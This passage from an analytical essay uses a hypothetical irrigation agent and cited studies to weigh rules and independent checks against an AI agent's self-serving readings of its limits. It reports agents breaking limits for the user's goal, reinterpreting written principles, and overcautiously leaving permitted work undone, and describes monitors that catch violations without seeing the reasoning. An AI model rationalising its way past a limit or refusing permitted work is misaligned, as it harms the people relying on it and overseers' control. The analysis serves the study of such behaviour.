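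A biased conclusion can still be useful alongside other evidence. At the stakes used earlier, pumping gains 1 or loses 1.5, so it breaks even at a credence of 0.6. The agent's own reasoning is never enough to justify pumping, and the former assistant's answer alone is worth only 0.03. But if the agent pumps only when it has concluded "lax" and the assistant independently agrees, its credence when it pumps is 0.72. Using both is worth 0.216 − 0.084 × 1.5 = 0.09, three times as much as the assistant's answer alone.

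The designer could also have someone else judge the conclusion without hearing the argument for it. In Howe and Carroll's experiment, the small monitor caught some violations only when it could not see the reasoning. The designer could ask a second agent whether a well beside a river counts as river water, without telling it about the crop or showing it the first agent's argument.

### A written rule about convenient conclusions

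Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models, generally favours good values and judgment over strict rules and decision procedures. One reason is that a model with good judgment can find the best action in situations that a rule's author did not foresee. The well is such a situation, but the agent's judgment there could be biased.

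A developer might add a rule that the agent should be especially careful before concluding that a limit does not apply if that conclusion would let it finish its task. In the irrigation example, the simplest version would forbid the agent to pump based on its own reasoning alone. Without the rule, an agent that took its conclusions at face value would pump 69% of the time, rightly in 27% of all cases and wrongly in 42%. At the stakes above, the wrongful pumping loses 0.63 and the rightful pumping gains 0.27, so the rule improves the expected outcome by 0.36.

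The rule does harm only when the lax reading is correct, because the agent then leaves the well unused even though it was allowed to use it and had correctly worked this out. If the agent wrongly concluded "lax" in only 10% of the cases where the strict reading is correct, the same rule would leave it worse off by 0.27 − 0.07 × 1.5 = 0.165. The rule breaks even at an error rate of about 26%. An agent that already discounted its conclusions properly would gain nothing from the rule, and could lose by discounting them twice.

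The rule would also miss many violations, because the agents in Lee and colleagues' sample cited the user's goal far more often than an exception. An agent that accepts that a limit applies but breaks it for the user's sake has not reached a convenient conclusion about the limit. To prevent such violations, the developer would need a separate rule about whether the limit or the user's goal takes priority.

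The agent could also reinterpret the warning, as Howe and Carroll's model did with its written principles. An irrigation agent that the farm had rewarded for saving crops might conclude that its reading of "river" was obviously correct rather than convenient. The developer could make this harder by tying the rule to something the agent does not have to judge, such as whether the action would use water from an unapproved source.

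The rule should apply whenever a reading benefits the agent, whether that reading is permissive or strict. If the farm penalised every breach heavily but imposed no penalty for lost crops, the convenient conclusion would be that the well was forbidden. An agent that accepted this too readily would leave plants to die when the designer had meant to allow the well, and a rule that applied only to permissive readings would not catch the mistake.

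How much harm the rule does depends mainly on what the agent can do instead of pumping. If it can message the designer and get an answer within an hour, the crop loses at most an hour of water. In Lee and colleagues' scenarios, everyone with authority to approve the action was away until the task ended, so the agent could comply only by stopping and reporting what it had left undone. If the irrigation agent's designer were unreachable all summer, the crop could die under the same rule.
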